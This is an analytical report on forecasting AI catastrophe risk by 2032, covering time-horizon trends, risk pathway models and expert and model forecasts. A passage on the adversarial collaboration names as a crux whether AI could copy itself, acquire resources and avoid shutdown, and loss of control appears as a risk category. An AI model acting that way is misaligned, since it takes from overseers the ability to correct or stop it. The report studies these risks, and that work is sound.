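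Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one small fault, because each step depends on the last. But a month-long project can be split into parts, and one that would take a person years is usually a collection of shorter jobs. Agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore run projects of any size by dividing up the work, and a horizon of "2,100 working years" would then have no clear meaning. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long task. A colleague has suggested measuring the time a team would need instead.

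The same proportional increase in task length can be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount whenever the time a task takes humans is multiplied by the same factor. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may have come from crossing this easy stretch, which models have now passed.

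The most serious dispute is over whether success on tidy test tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can mark them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark scores implied that the best model of 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The companies' data implied task lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Part of the gap arises because some of the companies' figures were for other models, but when Naam compared the same models, the benchmark projections were still 33 and 41 times too long.

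The gap between real research and METR's tests is smaller at 50% reliability. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours in real research, compared with 16 hours or more on METR's tests. The 80% figure is also uncertain, because critics told Naam that some of the tasks researchers hand over may be impossible. If more than a fifth were, no system could reach 80% at any task length.

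Other tests support the same general point. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. However, a low success rate in ordinary work is only partly reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may not need the near-perfect reliability that an employer does. One success may be enough if the attacker can easily try again and see at once whether an attempt has worked.

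### What could bend the trend

METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because there is no slowdown in the data yet. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the trend could still level off before 2032 despite the good fit. To judge whether it will, a forecaster has to look at what drives the trend.

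The supply of chips and electricity limits how fast AI can grow. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, lists chip supply bottlenecks and a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, among the factors that would slow this growth. New factories and power stations take years to build, so developers cannot remove these limits quickly.

Money may run out sooner. A company that spends $10 billion on computing this year and triples the amount every year would be spending $7.3 trillion after six years, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. Such growth must slow before 2032 unless AI earns enormous sums, and CFG notes that a global recession could cut off funding earlier.

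Data could also limit progress. Developers have already used much of the good text available, and CFG asks whether they can increase the supply fivefold, for example by having models generate it. Recent progress has relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. The faster doubling since 2024 may therefore not extend to work such as managing people or running a laboratory. It may also be partly temporary, because developers were shifting computing power to reinforcement learning, which had previously received little, and they can make that shift only once.

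AI could also speed up the trend by doing AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the increase but had no decisive evidence. If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same factor, a seven-month doubling time would fall to 3.7 months. Automated AI research alone could therefore move the trend from the slow row of the table to one of the fast ones.

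Outsiders cannot check this well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR (2026) judged the latest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

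Bottlenecks limit how much such automation can speed up research. Suppose AI makes four-fifths of research work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole process then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the process could never run more than five times faster. Much of the disagreement about explosive progress is over the size of the part AI doesn't speed up, which includes waiting for large experiments and choosing what to try next.

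### How scenarios handle the uncertainty

*AI 2027* assumes that AI speeds up AI research and that the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + …, which never exceeds 40 months, so the projected horizon becomes infinite in the spring of 2030. That is impossible in practice, so the scenario needs a separate assumption about where the acceleration would stop, which cannot be derived from the past trend.

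Early progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes. Its authors later measured progress at 65% of the scenario's pace. If the whole scenario ran at that pace, superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029 instead of the end of 2027, which is still well before 2032. According to Naam, the project's leaders still expect very fast progress fairly soon, based on their recent updates.

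For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios completed in April 2025, CFG started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine that were fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3% in an election result. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 possible futures. CFG discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

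The team left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered such futures plausible but less relevant to decisions. A committee therefore can't estimate the probability of a bad outcome by counting how many of the remaining scenarios end badly, because that count reflects what the team thought worth planning for. CFG says that its scenarios are not predictions.

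The OECD takes the simplest approach to possible changes in the trend, with a separate scenario for each of four broad possibilities. Its scenarios end in 2030, two years short of 2032. If AI's task horizon doubled every four months, it would grow another 64-fold in those two years.

### From an ability to a catastrophe

A risk model describes, step by step, how an ability could lead to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides this path into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological misuse, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a harmful agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The paper applies this structure to six kinds of catastrophic risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical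 conflict. Its definition of catastrophe covers harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

The paper maps pathways but gives no probabilities, which is common in work on AI, where numbers get less emphasis than in financial risk modelling. The map still helps a standards committee, because a requirement could interrupt a pathway at each step. But the committee cannot use it to judge how likely a whole pathway is.

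To estimate the probability of the whole sequence, a modeller gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies these probabilities together. The example below is invented and does not estimate any real danger. It concerns one group's misuse of AI by the end of 2032 and defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
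| A model exists that could give serious help | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| People who want to do harm get access to it | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| One group of them tries | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The attempt works technically | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Defences fail to contain it | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| More than a million people die | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **All six steps** | **0.0008%** | **0.05%** | **2.2%** |

Multiplying the central figures gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.00048, or about one chance in 2,100. Each range in the table looks reasonable, but the highest result is about 2,700 times the lowest. If the errors in the six steps are independent, they will partly cancel, and the plausible range narrows to roughly 0.007% to 0.24%, which is still a factor of more than 30. But the errors may well be correlated, because someone who underestimates AI will probably set several steps too low.

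The number of attempts can matter even more. In the central column, the last three steps give a group that tries a 0.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 20 groups tried, each with the same independent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.994²⁰, or about 11%. A model that allows for only one attempt would leave out this added risk. Cheap, widely available AI could raise the danger a great deal by increasing the number of attempts, even if no single attacker became more likely to succeed.

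Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps also suits some dangers better than others. Chin classes weapons misuse as linear, with one step leading to the next. In tightly connected systems such as finance or supply chains, small failures can make one another worse, and people may be unable to list the steps until afterwards. A sum over known routes will also tend to be too low, because it omits any route the modeller has not thought of.

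### An experiment on one link

Researchers can test some of the steps. The fourth, whether an attempt works technically, depends partly on how much AI helps someone without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

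The result is useful because it measures people's hands-on work, while most evidence on this subject comes from written tests of the models. A model may answer correctly and still not get a beginner through the practical work. The result also contrasts with OpenAI's decision in 2025 to raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make such weapons. A modeller who had assumed that mid-2025 AI made novices five times as likely to succeed should have lowered that estimate considerably.

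A trial that finds no significant difference can rule out a very large effect but still miss a dangerous one. Suppose researchers split 153 people into two nearly equal groups, and one in ten succeeds without AI. If AI doubled that rate to one in five, the trial would still be more likely than not to miss the effect. It would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect only if AI raised the rate to around 27%.

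The trial also tested only novices, and trained people may gain more or less from AI. It did not test the other steps, such as whether anyone would try or whether defences would hold. The models were at least a generation old when the results appeared, and they will be seven years old by 2032. Repeating the trial every year or two with current models would be more informative than any single result, because it would produce a trend for a step that is now estimated mostly by judgement.

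### Asking insurers for a price

Insurers have experience with the last step, estimating the scale of the damage. For years the US government has required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for the Treasury's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The government would specify the event and insurers would estimate what it would cost them, without needing data from a real disaster.

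Such an exercise would estimate an event's damage in money, which a committee could compare with the cost of a precaution, but it would help less with estimating its probability. For an event that would cost $100 billion, the expected loss over six years is $48 million with the central probability from the invented example, but about $0.8 million with the low one and $2.2 billion with the high one. Even if insurers estimated the damage carefully, the price of insurance would depend mainly on how likely they thought the event was, and they have no claims history on which to base that judgment.

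Insurers may not be ready to answer either. Hinton (2026) reported in September, in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, that RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson had read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most companies had taken no position on whether their policies cover losses from AI. A company that does not know whether it would have to pay for such losses cannot easily estimate how much it would owe.

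Insurers' figures would also leave out the largest losses. Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurers pay only up to the limits in their policies, and much of what a society would lose in a catastrophe is uninsured. Their estimates would therefore be a lower bound on the damage, and the shortfall would grow with the severity of the event.

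## How likely do forecasters think an AI catastrophe is by the early 2030s?

Forecasters usually estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe directly, after varying amounts of thought and discussion. They rarely calculate it from the probabilities of the steps that would lead to one. Published estimates for 2030 range from 0.0001% to 50%, and much of that spread arises because they concern different events.

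### The main estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which held the XPT in 2022, now runs a standing panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its members as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes and also included superforecasters and members of the public. The institute published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

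The Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard collects forecasts from AI models instead of people. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the dashboard takes the median of answers from four leading models, each from a different model family. Every week the models search the web, read what they find and submit probabilities with short reasons, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

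Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others wrote. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, the highest being "catastrophic".

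The table sets these beside the older XPT figures, which come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Forecast | Date | Respondents | Harm caused by AI | Statistic | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, wave 9 | May–June 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Median | 0.3% | 2% |
| AIRO | September 2026 | Four AI models | At least 10% of humanity dies | Median | 0.47% | 6% |
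| Delphi study | September–November 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Mean | At least 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 | Not asked |
| XPT | June–October 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Median | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| XPT | June–October 2022 | 30 AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Median | 0.35% | 5% |

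The XPT experts of 2022 and the LEAP experts of 2026 gave almost the same probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. But the XPT experts were forecasting about eight years ahead and the LEAP experts only four and a half, so the implied risk per year rose from roughly 0.04% to 0.07%. The two groups were made up of different people, so this is weak evidence that any individual became more worried. XPT participants also forecast the risk of extinction, defined as AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. For 2030, the median forecast was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among experts.

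Some prominent individuals give much higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The highest recent figure comes from Nikola Jurkovic of METR, who thinks humanity is about as likely as not to be destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down (Faisal, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, 2026). Such figures are hard to compare because some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

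### Why some figures are under 1% and others over 10%

The Delphi study's definition of catastrophe is much easier to meet than LEAP's, which helps explain why the study looks far more pessimistic. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, while the Delphi study's is one million deaths. In the Delphi study, an outcome that killed no one could also qualify if it caused a financial loss of $100 billion or a harm such as the global collapse of democracy or privacy.

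The financial threshold is especially low. In its forecasts of smaller incidents, AIRO treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, a million deaths would equal $2.2 trillion in damage, 22 times the loss that counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage every year. If an expert adds up losses over five years, a risk that costs $10 billion a year would only need to double to count as a catastrophe. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Even if AI progress was slow, LEAP's median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Interpolating between these forecasts gives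 a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030, which is well above the threshold.

Much of that crime would happen without AI. A reader of *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the Delphi researchers' post about their study, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk. If not, AI might simply be associated with existing dangers because people use it in almost everything. LEAP's forecasts partly answer this question for cybercrime. The median expert expected losses of $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress was rapid, $24 billion more than if it was slow.

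The choice of statistic also matters, because a few very high answers can raise the mean without changing the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked how likely future AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no date set. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The Delphi figures are means, so medians would probably put fewer than 18 risks above 10%.

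Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. This is consistent with AIRO's 0.47% for 2030, because Kauk's question had no deadline and AIRO's figure rises to 12.3% by 2100. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have published, including expert surveys. AIRO's models can look up such estimates too, so their rough agreement with LEAP is not independent confirmation. Forecasts for 2050 also vary among AIRO's models, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

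The choice of respondents can make an even larger difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. For the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk and asked them to rate only risks in their own fields. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 took part. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

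The headline Delphi figures also assume that companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks for five years. In a second set of estimates, the experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective measures. The chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, the highest on the list, fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the chance of one from competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The researchers described the measures in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

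Combining the 18 risks into one probability would be misleading, because one disaster could count under several categories. A biological weapon made with AI's help, for instance, fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The risks are therefore not independent. If they were, and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask forecasters for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from their results.

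### If AI progresses quickly

LEAP's participants also made forecasts for two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% in the slow future and 1% in the rapid one, about 12 times as high. For later dates the rapid figure was five times the slow one, at 5% against 1% by 2050 and 10% against 2% by 2100.

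Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast AI progress adds to the danger by leaving society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would ever become catastrophic. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protections before that happened.

If progress could only be rapid, with a 1% risk, or slow, with a 0.08% risk, the experts' overall figure of 0.3% would suggest that they gave rapid progress about a 24% chance. In an earlier wave, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to judge in 2030 that the rapid scenario had best matched events. This is not a 23% probability of rapid progress, though the Forecasting Research Institute first reported it as one and changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two numbers may be close by coincidence, since many futures lie between slow and rapid and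 medians need not combine as a weighted average. A standards committee that expects rapid progress should still start from the 1% estimate rather than the overall 0.3%.

AIRO's four models also forecast a higher risk of catastrophe if AI progresses faster. Each model first forecast the top AI score on a general index of capabilities in March 2027. It then assumed that the score would be at the 75th percentile of that forecast, a level it gave AI a one-in-four chance of beating, and its forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 rose. Across the four models, the increase was a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

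*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about a more specific risk, an epidemic that people cause by accident or on purpose and that kills 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance over six years would be 1.8% at the lower rate and 8.7% at the higher one. The experts attributed this difference, about seven percentage points, to AI.

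### A smaller disaster

LEAP also covered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. If it does happen, both experts and superforecasters see a 25% chance that it will be by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will be by 2035.

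Multiplying the experts' medians gives a 0.62 × 0.25, or about 15%, chance of such an event by 2031. The same method gives about 17% for the superforecasters. However, this method can overstate the median forecast. For example, three experts might put the chance of the event by 2050 at 20%, 62% and 90%, and the share of that chance falling by 2031 at 25%, 10% and 60%. The medians are 62% and 25%, which again gives about 15%, but the experts' own probabilities for 2031 are 5%, 6% and 54%, with a median of only 6%. In other cases, the method can give too low a figure. The institute could find the actual median by multiplying each person's answers first.

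This event is a better comparison for the Delphi study than the death of a tenth of humanity, because the financial threshold is the same. Any single event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also meet LEAP's definition. Yet the Delphi experts gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, more than the 15% that LEAP's figures imply for every kind of AI disaster by 2031. The lower threshold therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and the rest must come from factors such as intangible harms, losses added up over several years, the use of means and the choice of experts.

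LEAP's participants most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. In Kauk's study, which considered extinction or permanent disempowerment, loss of control was the main cause in 88% of the language models' answers. A standard written for the most likely disaster may therefore differ from one written for the worst. Harford adds that people can observe whether forecasts of smaller losses come true, which may tell them something about the larger risks.

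### Estimates for the end of 2032

None of these sources gives a probability for 2032, but one can interpolate between their figures for 2030 and 2050. The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same in every year from 2031 to 2050. If P is the probability of a catastrophe by the end of a given year, then:

1 − P₂₀₃₂ = (1 − P₂₀₃₀) × ((1 − P₂₀₅₀) / (1 − P₂₀₃₀))^(2/20)

The exponent is 2/20 because the end of 2032 is two years into the 20-year period.

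| AI kills a tenth of humanity | By end of 2030 | By end of 2050 | By end of 2032 (interpolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 0.17% |
| LEAP experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 0.47% |
| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 1.0% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |

The risk could instead be concentrated in a few years. Forecasters can't give a lower probability for a longer period without contradicting themselves, so the LEAP experts' overall median for 2032 must lie between 0.3% and 2%. It would approach 2% only if most of them thought nearly all the danger up to 2050 would come by 2032.

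For the smaller event, 25% of the risk falls by 2031 and 50% by 2035. If that share rises evenly and both dates mean the end of the year, it reaches 31% by the end of 2032. Multiplying that 31% by 62% gives about 19%, though the same caution about combining medians applies. The forecasts of LEAP's experts therefore imply roughly a one-in-five chance of a serious AI disaster by the end of 2032 and a one-in-200 chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity.

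### Comparison with risks in other industries

Saeri and colleagues, citing American dam-safety guidelines, argue that many risk-management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and probably require action to reduce it. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, made the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026).

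The comparison is inexact. Engineers can estimate the risk of a dam failing partly from inspections and records of past failures, whereas the Delphi figures summarise opinions, as the researchers say. The study also rates deaths, financial losses and intangible harms, such as the loss of civil rights, on one five-level scale, and the researchers concede that different harms at the same level may not be equally bad.

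But LEAP's lower probability is no more reassuring, because the event is so much worse. A 0.3% chance of 800 million deaths means 2.4 million expected deaths, compared with 100,000 for a 10% chance of one million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, recommends ranking risks by likelihood and impact together. A committee that did this and accepted both figures would prioritise the less likely event.

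The Delphi experts also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. They gave governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study treats as one group, four or five out of five for most risks, about the same as the developers of general-purpose AI. Users and the public were the most exposed but had little power to reduce the danger. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that other safety-critical industries have the same imbalance and manage it with mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability. It describes such arrangements for AI as missing or at an early stage.

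### When governments step in

LEAP's participants also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought that companies would restrain themselves enough to make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

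On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released both. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6, which is closer to what the question described, but the government had requested this rather than ordered it. Even if neither case meets the question's exact wording, the US government was limiting access to frontier models four years before the panel's median date.

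## Can the probability of something that has never happened guide a decision?

The median LEAP expert put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%. There are no past cases to check that figure against, so a standards committee may reasonably ask why it should spend money because of it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on such numbers. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, concerns human extinction, but much of it applies to smaller catastrophes too.

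### Past cases, theory and track records

Most estimates of risk start from past cases. An insurer judges a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only a fifth. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

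Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and neither follows known laws as asteroid impacts do.

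Both objections are weaker for smaller disasters. Infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, the causes that LEAP's participants thought most likely, have long histories. A committee could start from their base rates and then argue about how much AI changes them.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, including a quarter who gave almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation anyone might offer, with hardly any quantitative models.

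Waiting to see who is right won't help much. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.3% chance over six years, another gives it 3%, and the six years pass without one. The two had given this outcome probabilities of 99.7% and 97%, so it favours the lower forecast by a factor of only:

0.997 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Someone who started out trusting both forecasters equally would now give the one who gave the lower probability a 50.7% chance of being the better guide. They would need about 109 such periods in a row, or more than 650 years, to favour that forecaster by 20 to 1.

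Testing people on many other rare events would be quicker. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that detecting this flaw would take around a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. But they assume that the forecasters answer different questions, mostly about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough under either score. A tournament of that size is feasible, but it would not show whether the skill carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does. They point out that if someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced that aliens were about to land, the record would not make the claim more believable.

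The XPT's results also don't help anyone choose between the worried and unworried forecasters, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. A modest relationship may still exist, since 38 resolved questions measure forecasting skill too imprecisely to reveal one.

### What divides concerned and sceptical forecasters

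In spring 2023 the institute ran an eight-week "adversarial collaboration" to find out why careful people disagree so much about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, where a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

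The two groups had started at 25% and 0.10%, and the debate caused little of even this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The groups also agreed about how capable AI would become, with both giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Even their forecasts of severe harm from AI within a thousand years were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

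Much of the disagreement was about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

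The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. A committee that starts work now can't expect the dispute to be settled before its standard is ready.

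A decision may not need to wait for agreement on the probability, because several sceptics found their own low estimates alarming. One told the Forecasting Research Institute that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. But the project had 22 participants, and the concerned half came through its funder and the effective altruism movement, so other sceptics may be less willing to act.

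### When the worst cases dominate

Even an accurate probability can mislead if it says nothing about how bad the event would be. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, made this argument about COVID-19. A quantity is fat-tailed if a few extreme cases make up most of the total, as with deaths in wars and pandemics. For large values, the chance that the harm X exceeds a level x often follows a power law:

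P(X > x) = (L/x)^α

Here L sets the scale, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of past cases never converges, however many cases it includes. Taleb and colleagues estimate that α is below 1 for pandemic deaths.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, show what a forecast for a single threshold leaves out. The expected harm from events above a threshold K is:

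K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with x running from K upwards

P(x) is short for P(X > x). Multiplying the probability by the size of the threshold gives only the first term of the expected loss. For a 1% chance that more than a million people die, that term is 10,000 expected deaths. The total is 20,000 if the tail exponent α is 2, but 1.8 million if α is 0.5, even with deaths capped at the world's population of about 8 billion. The same 1% forecast is compatible with expected losses that differ by a factor of almost 90.

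The LEAP forecasts imply a very fat tail for AI disasters. The threshold rises 16-million-fold from at least 50 deaths to 800 million, but the implied probability by the end of 2032 falls only about 40-fold, from 19% to 0.47%, which gives an α of about 0.2. This figure is rough because the smaller disaster can also qualify by causing $100 billion of damage, but allowing for that raises α only to about 0.4. On these forecasts, nearly all the expected deaths come from the most extreme outcomes.

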